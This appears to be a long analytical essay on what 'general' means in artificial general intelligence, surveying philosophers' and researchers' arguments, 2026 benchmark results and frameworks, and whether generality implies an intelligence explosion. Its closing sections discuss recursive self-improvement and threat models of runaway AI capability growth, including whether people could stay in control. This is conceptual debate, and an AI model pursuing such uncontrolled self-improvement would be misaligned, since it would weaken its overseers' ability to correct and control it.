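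Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't convincing either. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation once someone supplies the right program, whereas a learner has to find the program itself.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Turing's idea of universality was about computation, and Easwaran doubts Turing would have applied it to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original, and intelligent behaviour often has to be quick. Easwaran thinks much of the debate wrongly mixes human intelligence with universal computation.

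Hassabis needs a stricter standard for AGI than being an approximate Turing machine, since he describes today's foundation models that way too, yet he treats AGI as still to come. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and said it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, has a similar standard. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience.

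The remark about the 747 is a better argument. Humans didn't evolve to design aircraft or do calculus. Either people can go well beyond the tasks that evolution prepared them for, or the range of those tasks is so wide that calling humans specialised isn't very informative. But the 747 took centuries of writing, teaching and organised work, so it is partly evidence of what societies can do, rather than individuals.

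Some of the disagreement is only about the word. In the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one reader points out that LeCun denied there was any such thing as AGI but expected machines to surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Another reader says humans can learn "anything not everything". This seems about right, if "anything" means any of a very large number of skills. One person could become a surgeon, a violinist or a tax lawyer, but is unlikely to have time to master all three.

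### Trade-offs and phlogiston

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also rejects general intelligence, but for a different reason. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural". According to *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), she argued in a conference talk that there are many cognitive capacities and that no single agent can maximize all of them. The abstract of her Santa Fe Institute lecture *Transmission Versus Truth* illustrates this with the stages of human life. Children explore widely, adults use what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. Each stage needs motives and ways of thinking that conflict with those of the others.

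Trade-offs like these rule out an agent that is best at everything, but an agent can still be fairly good at a great many things. Gopnik's own example is a species whose members explore, exploit and teach within one lifetime. Blake Richards, who works on both AI and neuroscience, accepts that no system can do every possible task and that designers eventually have to choose which tasks to prioritize. But the set of all tasks includes bizarre ones that nobody needs done, and humans prove that a human degree of generality is possible.

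Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants scientists to abandon the concept of general intelligence. In a seminar abstract for the Santa Fe Institute, she compares it to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. Chemists dropped the idea once they could explain burning as a reaction with oxygen. In a post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor says a richer scientific account can better explain anything that "general intelligence" was once used to explain.

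This is a serious objection to general intelligence as a hidden cause. If memory, planning and knowledge of language explain a person's performance, "general intelligence" may add nothing to the explanation. Psychologists still dispute whether the g factor is such a cause. But the comparison with phlogiston doesn't affect "general" as a description of the range of tasks a system can do. 4gravitons compares AGI to a word processor. No single scientific property unites everything a word processor does, but people know what the term means, and word processors changed office work. AGI could similarly name a product that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

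### General for which tasks?

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and a budget of resources such as computation, memory and time. Dhar and colleagues had already treated generality as relative to a distribution of tasks, and Majumdar adds the budget.

People are not universally general either. Majumdar notes that they are competent at the tasks their environment and culture present, but routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. "Humans are general" can still be a true and useful statement about the tasks people meet in human life.

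Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, but the proof doesn't support this. In the proof, a system counts as broad if it fails no more than a set share of tasks, and Majumdar assumes a change larger than that share. If the limit is 5% and the system fails 1% of tasks, the mix would have to change by more than four percentage points before the system could exceed the limit. Only a system already at the limit could stop counting as broad after an arbitrarily small change.

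Differences in range also make some comparisons of generality impossible. Easwaran calls humans more general than thermostats, calculators and most bacteria. But he thinks some animals, corporations and neural networks are too different from people for either to count as "more general", and prefers to say they have "different ranges of generality". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the assumption he rejects, that every intelligence can be placed on a single scale and humans are the standard example of a general one.

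### What follows for LLMs

If "general" means universal, neither LLMs nor people are general. A critic who uses this standard can't cite human intelligence as an example of the generality that LLMs lack. To show that humans are general and LLMs aren't, the critic has to name a difference between them, such as the lasting learning that a nurse gets from her first year on a ward. Defenders of LLMs likewise can't cite human abilities as proof that a universal machine is feasible.

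LeCun's case against LLMs doesn't depend on the meaning of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues repeat his argument that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 1,000, that is about 0.004%. The formula assumes errors are independent, and treating the result as the chance of success also assumes the model can never recover from a mistake. The second assumption fails for models that check and revise their work. Researchers can measure how often these models recover without deciding whether to call them general.

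*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular fields. It concludes that a system with millions of specialised modules, for tasks such as diagnosing eye disease, managing supply chains and handling legal documents, should therefore count as genuine general intelligence. On this view, broad training coverage would be enough to make an LLM generally intelligent, whether or not it had a capacity shared across tasks.

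That conclusion leaves out how people acquire expertise. A lawyer who moves into supply chains can learn the new work without anyone building a module for it. A collection of specialists that couldn't add new skills would cover many human tasks when first built, but fewer as the work changed.

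## General as human-like range: the case that current models qualify

A universal standard excludes people, so the obvious alternative is a human one. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) applied a human standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, and concluded that current LLMs meet it. Two of the four are philosophers, and the other two work on machine learning and linguistics.

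They start from the informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then say that general intelligence means having enough breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) and enough depth (doing well in those domains). They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but Daily Nous quotes their view that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

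Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. We judge this from what people say and do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check for understanding, and no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
3. It is only fair to judge machines by the same evidence.
4. The leading LLMs show enough breadth and depth.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of such behaviour, so these LLMs have it.

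Erika Johnson, writing for their university, lists four things that they don't require of a generally intelligent system. It can make mistakes, as experts do in their own fields. It can be unable to do some cognitive tasks, because no person can do all of them. It doesn't have to surpass humans, which would be superintelligence. These three follow from the principle that people have general intelligence, so a standard that people fail can't define it. Fourth, the system doesn't have to work like a human brain, which they regard as only one possible design.

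Few critics deny the first step. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, as too remote from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and so answers the question in Chen and colleagues' title with yes in one sense and no in another. That description seems right, but abilities can span a wide range without forming a single capacity. It does mean that somebody has to specify which abilities are included.

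### Three tiers of evidence

The evidence for the fourth step comes in three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. In March 2025, researchers at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the humans. The second tier is expert performance, which includes gold medals at mathematical olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues claimed only that LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and noted that few humans reach the third.

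Nine months later, an LLM played a large part in a discovery that arguably belongs in the third tier. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

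How much of this discovery was Claude's own depends on how much the guidance contributed. Either way, it is evidence of depth in one domain, not of a wider range. The argument in Nature didn't depend on such a discovery, because most people are generally intelligent without making one.

The proof matters more as an answer to the critics. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had played down LLMs' solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is well known. They also said that LLMs mostly search and recombine existing techniques. That could still be true of this proof, but it is also true of many human proofs.

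Combining the achievements of different systems also doesn't show the range of any one of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The discovery is therefore weak evidence for the claim people were making at the time, that Astra itself is AGI.

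### Look-up tables and imitation fruit

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because a large enough look-up table could handle any task that runs through a keyboard. Ned Block, another philosopher, made this idea famous in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Maudlin says that nobody would call such a system intelligent, though they would call its programmers intelligent.

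No one could build the table. With ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. In his view, the example shows that an unintelligent system can produce good behaviour, and leaves open how big such a system has to be. He thinks LLMs have shown that it can be much smaller than the universe.

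That last claim assumes its conclusion, since LLMs can show this only if they are unintelligent. Size also matters more than Maudlin allows. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so it can't store 10¹⁰⁰ replies. It has to compute them with procedures that each work for a great many conversations.

The look-up table example shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation requires only that the other explanations are worse. A complete look-up table isn't a possible explanation of a real LLM's behaviour, though a very large collection of narrow procedures still is.

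Maudlin's second argument is better. He says that a quick look in a grocery store is usually enough to tell that something is a fruit, but it wouldn't be if the store might stock carefully made imitations. In the same way, a good exam paper from an unassisted human is strong evidence of intelligence because we know roughly what kind of thing produced it. The same paper is weaker evidence if it comes from a system that engineers built to write like a human. On this view, considering a machine's origins is ordinary reasoning from all the evidence, not a bias against machines.

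Suppose, for illustration, that we are 50% confident that a candidate is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent candidate passes the exam 90% of the time. If a human without general intelligence would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises our confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. If a machine without general intelligence would pass 60% of the time because it had trained on similar exams, a pass raises our confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

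The third step of the argument therefore needs amending. Fairness requires the same standard of proof for humans and machines, but they may need different evidence to meet it. The calculation also shows how a machine could meet it. If training on similar material wouldn't help with a test, a machine without general intelligence might pass only 1% of the time, and a pass would again raise our confidence to 99%. But when another reader asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever convince him, he answered that output alone could not, because of the look-up table. His point about origins is a reason to look for tests that are harder to prepare for, but it doesn't support that answer.

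In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) similarly complains that the AI industry has turned Turing's question into a design goal. He says it is circular to build a system and evaluate it with the same tests. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, since pretraining rewards a model for writing what people write. It has less force against tests whose results don't depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a formal proof either passes the checker or doesn't. The first tier of evidence is therefore much weaker than the best parts of the second.

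### Range and mechanism

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. An LLM could have a human-like range of abilities without having human-like mechanisms, so evidence that it lacks the mechanisms isn't automatically evidence that it lacks the range.

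Chen and colleagues claim only that LLMs have a human-like range of abilities. They describe them as an "alien" form of intelligence. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, made a similar comparison, saying that the arrival of chatbots was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us in an eerily human way.

Much of the case against current models concerns how they produce their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. The pigeons' success didn't imply that they could reason abstractly about what they saw. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a more recent study in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the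 evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident answers.

They present this as a hidden difference in process, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour. A test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would have detected it. Such a test would also detect hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too. A reader at Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is thin, and that an LLM's errors are much harder to predict. If so, LLMs lack an ability that people have, and this counts against their range whatever the mechanism.

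In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, several readers said that LLMs can only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. One reader who works on the subject replied that interpolation is hard even to define for an LLM, because inputs can differ along so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples. The same reader pointed to induction heads, small circuits inside LLMs that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. These circuits work on sequences the model has never seen, which is difficult to describe as interpolation. They carry out a procedure rather than retrieve a stored answer, though copying a pattern is still a long way from general intelligence.

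The distinction also raises a problem for the fifth step. If "general intelligence" means a human-like range of abilities, it describes the models' behaviour and can't also explain it. If it means a capacity shared across tasks, it could explain the behaviour, but so could broad training coverage. The argument in Nature therefore gives good grounds for saying that LLMs have much of the human range, but much weaker grounds for saying that a shared capacity produces it.

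### Bodies and goals

LLMs have no bodies, but Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to count this against their intelligence. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the four had themselves defined AGI by what humans can do, which is already anthropocentric. Story counts motor control among humans' core cognitive abilities, so the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still not have AGI as they defined it.

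They could reply that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for some gaps. The first reply conflicts with Google DeepMind's recent list of human cognitive abilities, which includes movement. The second is better, but it leaves open how many gaps are too many. They could also drop the informal definition and keep only "enough breadth and depth", which would avoid Story's objection but be vaguer.

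Will Conner, another commenter, notes that Hawking did have a body, and that the examples are about intelligence rather than general intelligence. He thinks the serious argument for embodiment is that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. An LLM that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again does some of this without a body, though only in environments a computer can reach.

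Conner makes a similar objection about goals. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The four concede that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare LLMs to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner says this hardly engages with the idea that general intelligence requires agency. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, an otherwise sympathetic blog post, calls the lack of agency probably the strongest remaining objection.

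One reader at Leiter Reports argued that generality in particular might require goals, because nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation. On this view, a system that can't decide what is worth doing has to wait for a user who can, and the general intelligence then belongs to the user. Another reader replied that reasoning models already appear to set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. This reader thought companies could build systems with more independent goals but don't want to sell unpredictable products.

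The ability to find subgoals answers much of the objection that LLMs lack agency. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning, so it can find a goal that nobody has stated. It was still playing because ARC Prize had asked it to, but surgeons and translators also spend most of their working day on goals that other people bring to them, and their work takes a good deal of intelligence. Agency seems to matter more for whether an LLM could run its own life than for whether it has a human-like range of cognitive abilities.

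### Saying what is in the range

To test whether LLMs have a human-like range, researchers need a list of abilities and a human standard for each. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI set a standard by measuring the percentile of skilled adults that a system matches, but they don't include a list of tasks, and two later frameworks provide lists.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, with each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their results show that a total can hide uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero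 for storing new long-term memories.

Suppose one system scores 10 out of 10 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 9 out of 10 on all ten. Both total 90%, but the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 for the first system and 9 for the second.

The harsher calculation isn't obviously better. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after his brain surgery, would have had a profile similar to the first system's. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, and no one would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A zero matters to an employer who needs that ability, but whether it disqualifies a system from being "general" depends on which ability it is, and neither kind of average can settle that.

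*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of ten faculties rather than a single score. It came from a team at Google DeepMind that included Shane Legg, who in 2007 had wanted a measure of intelligence that made no reference to humans. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements and so on), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The philosophy professor uses it when she says which topics she knows little about.

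One proposal is to test each faculty by giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This produces a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The profile measures the range of what a system can do and makes no claim about how the system does it.

| Framework | What it covers | Human standard | Form of result |
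|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Tasks not specified | Percentile of skilled adults | A level, with breadth graded separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | A well-educated adult | One total out of 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Ten percentiles |

A natural pass mark would be to beat the median person on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample and would probably perform well in many real situations. But it would match half the sample only on each faculty separately. If the ten faculties correlated at about 0.5, as human mental tests typically do, and scores followed a normal distribution, only one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024.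 As a definition of general intelligence, this pass mark would exclude most people, which Chen and colleagues would regard as a reason to reject it. Burnell and colleagues don't propose it as a definition, and it may still be a sensible requirement for a product meant to replace many different workers.

The framework has no results for real systems yet, only three hypothetical profiles. Good tests exist for problem solving and knowledge, but there are large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Critics say LLMs lack some of these abilities, so the most relevant parts of the profile are also the hardest to fill in.

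### The uneven profile of late 2026

In the absence of a full profile, the best evidence is a collection of separate benchmarks. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
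| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | not given | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench (a test of AI agents) | not given | 41.4% |

Astra's scores are from AGI Society. Sol's are from The Next Web (2026), except the OSWorld 2.0 score, which is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it gives better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, so some of these figures are probably out of date.

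A model can solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and still fail more than half of AutomationBench. We would expect the few people who can solve such problems to manage most office software. But percentages on different benchmarks aren't on a common scale, because designers can make a benchmark as hard as they like. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a typical office worker's. Human percentiles of the kind that Burnell and colleagues propose would show which it is.

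A composite score hides unevenness in a model's abilities. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines the results of several tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 for both Astra and Sol, although Astra was far ahead on several individual benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3. An index can stay flat because lower scores on some tests cancel higher scores on others, or because it leaves out the tests on which scores improved. A buyer who saw only the index scores would wrongly conclude that the two models could do much the same things.

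Some of the unevenness in LLMs' abilities comes from what people leave out of their writing. On his blog, Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter said that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions give legal reasons, but some decisions also rest on views about policy or politics that the opinions leave out, so training on the opinions doesn't expose a model to those views. One reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Another thought that developers could train a model to reason more like a judge if they wanted to. Both may be right, but until developers do that, predicting judges' decisions will remain a gap in LLMs' range.

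### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that it is a mistake to picture AI, as people often do, as moving along a single line from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. A system with Astra's profile is hard to place on that line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to weight them. One reasonable formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while another equally reasonable formula might give it a very different number.

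They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people, sometimes within a single domain. Their example is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. An error that no human would make puts the system far below us only if we rank intelligence on a single scale. Otherwise it just shows a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

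Neither a single bizarre failure nor excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, settles whether a system is generally intelligent. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be little evidence of whether it could manage a warehouse. But enough failures together do count against a claim of general intelligence, because if each could be dismissed as a blind spot, no evidence could show that a system had a narrow range.

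Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether, which goes further than their argument requires. Two systems with different strengths may have no clear ranking, but a system that does better at everything ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. A superintelligence would beat people at practically everything, so the idea can be meaningful without a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that systems with some superhuman abilities and others at or below human level are much more likely than such a superintelligence. That is a forecast about how engineers will build AI, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

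Their argument does show that AI needn't pass through a humanlike stage, a point they credit to the philosopher Susan Schneider. She uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Even if developers fixed all their weaknesses, today's chatbots would have to become worse at some things to meet that description. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine before a superhuman one could be caught off guard.

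## Does "general" imply explosive growth?

Skill at AI research could matter more than any other strength in a model's uneven profile. A model that has it can help build its successor, which may then be better at AI research. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If it keeps speeding up and capability rises very far in a short time, the result is an intelligence explosion. Many people associate such an explosion with the word "general", and take "LLMs are generally intelligent" as a forecast of what LLMs are about to become.

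### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be far better than even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and said that human survival depended on building it early, in passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

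Good's definition covers both range (all intellectual activities) and level (far beyond any person), but his argument needs only machine design from that range. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines but was bad at poetry would set off the same sequence. The level matters because a machine no better than its designers would add only one more designer, although a company could then make thousands of copies.

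Later writers gave generality a bigger role in the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that the most natural reading of Good assumes a clear concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that some profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). In the podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet summarises the reasoning before questioning it: a general problem-solver could solve the problem of building such an AI.

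### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has done more than anyone since Good to connect general intelligence with explosive growth. He looks for general intelligence in differences between species, while psychologists studying the g factor look at differences between people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he notes that humans share 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet humans have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. Neither species evolved to live on the Moon, but humans can function there because methods such as learning from past observations work there as they do on Earth.

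Yudkowsky thinks a similar gap could exist between humans and more intelligent minds. In his example, someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. He describes the gap between humans and chimpanzees as similar but much larger, and sees no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of intelligence.

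The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a fairly small change in a brain can greatly widen what its owner can do. It is much weaker evidence about how fast capabilities can grow, because evolution took millions of years to produce both species and neither redesigned itself. Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as only one part of a broader question about how a system's power grows with more resources and further work on it, which he calls "capability gain". His example was the rapid improvement of Go programs, none of which redesigned itself.

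### Generality as a switch

A stronger view is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the property "binary" and says that any system with it is far more capable than any without it. The post presents this as the belief underlying the views of Yudkowsky and fellow researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth, but adds that it doesn't speak for them and that they may disagree with the framing.

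Its main analogy is to Turing-completeness, the computational universality that Hassabis attributed to brains. A machine either has this property or lacks it. The post argues that people are universal in a similar way because they can form abstractions, such as treating a mass of traders as a market, and then reason about the abstraction by its own rules. With pen and paper they can do this even for systems too big to hold in mind, so their limits are a matter of quantity.

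Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't imply a sudden leap in capability. Turing-completeness is easy to achieve, as the post says, and it determines what a machine can eventually compute, not how quickly. The post accepts a similar point about minds, noting that humans with modern brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations, and that an AI might also have to "grow" into its generality.

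The leap therefore depends on a further claim, which the post calls an "agency overhang": developers already train LLMs with far more computation than a minimal general system would need. If LLMs lack general intelligence, the first one to gain it would use all that computation from the start, and could surpass humans within a few training steps.

So it matters whether LLMs lack the property. The post gives the example of a model that is told that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and then works out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. The post attributes this to a ready-made procedure for arithmetic with a slot for the variable's name, and claims that the model has similar procedures, at higher levels of abstraction, for everything else it does. This is the coverage explanation of LLMs' range, with stored procedures in place of stored answers. On this account, an LLM can fill in slots but can't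 build a new procedure.

That account fits poorly with results from 2026. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and needed fewer moves than most people did. If this requires general intelligence, LLMs acquired it while their scores on those games rose through 8% and 30%, which is quick but doesn't look like a sudden switch. If it doesn't, systems can learn a good deal without general intelligence, and it is less clear what general intelligence would add. Neither answer refutes the post, which allows for a general system that still behaves mostly like a non-general one. But the post also says that outsiders would find it very hard to detect general intelligence in such a system, which makes the view hard to test before the leap it predicts.

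### Four steps from "general" to "explosive"

Without the switch, the inference from generality to an explosion goes roughly like this:

1. A general system can do AI research.
2. Its research improves the system, or the next version of it.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier.
4. Nothing else becomes the bottleneck.

Generality supports the first step, but only in some senses of the word. A system that can do every cognitive task humans can do is able to do AI research, since that is one of those tasks. But very few humans do AI research well. A system that matched an ordinary educated adult at everything would count as generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standard, but it would not be qualified to work as a researcher at a leading AI company. A common factor in test scores does not show whether any particular system can do research.

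The second step requires evidence that the research produces better AI. Generality affects how widely the benefit spreads. If a model's abilities depend on a shared capacity, work that makes it a better researcher should also make it better at chemistry and law. That shared capacity would make an explosion wider, but it wouldn't start one. If broad training coverage explains the model's range instead, developers might end up with a superb AI researcher that is no better than before at anything else.

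The third step depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances, and the fourth on the supply of chips, experiments and data. Generality somewhat supports the fourth step, because a general system can work on whatever is holding it back. Yudkowsky makes this point about the economy, which has kept growing partly because people find ways around shortages. A system that ran short of computing power could design a better chip, but would still have to wait for a factory to make it.

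A system can also speed up AI research without being generally intelligent. Much of this research consists of writing code, running experiments, reading logs and adjusting settings. The web has many examples of such work, and a computer can check much of it. A merely non-specific model, with a large store of narrow skills, could do a great deal of it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took this further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected many separate AI services, each doing a limited task, to automate AI research, including the development of new services. The collection would improve recursively without any one agent rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had already replied to this sort of view in the MIRI piece, arguing that it makes little difference whether there are a hundred agents or one if together they behave as though they were pursuing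 a goal. Drexler argues that the services needn't behave that way. The disagreement matters a lot for whether people could stay in control, but much less for how fast AI improves, since a collection of services could also improve quickly.

Humans show that general intelligence need not bring explosive growth. They are the standard case of general intelligence, and they took thousands of years to get from modern brains to writing. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence (an individual's cognitive capacity) from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. People have enormously increased their techne while their brains stayed much the same.

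Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that people can't copy or edit their brains, whereas a company can copy a model and change its weights. This difference is real and important to the argument, but it comes from being software, not from being general, and applies equally to a chess engine.

### When each doubling comes sooner

A simple model from the economics of research makes the third step exact. Let A be the capability of an AI system, measured by how much AI research it can do in a month, and let E be all the research effort so far. In suitable units, suppose that

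A = E^r

The exponent r is the number of times capability doubles when total effort doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did. But the system doing the work is now twice as capable, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the change in time:

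time for this doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 16 years |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5, 6 and so on, so infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years. No real system can double infinitely many times, so r must eventually fall, and what matters in practice is how far capability rises before then. At r = 1, growth is exponential, and a thousandfold gain takes ten years. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last even if the system keeps improving itself forever, so recursive self-improvement alone is not enough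 for an explosion.

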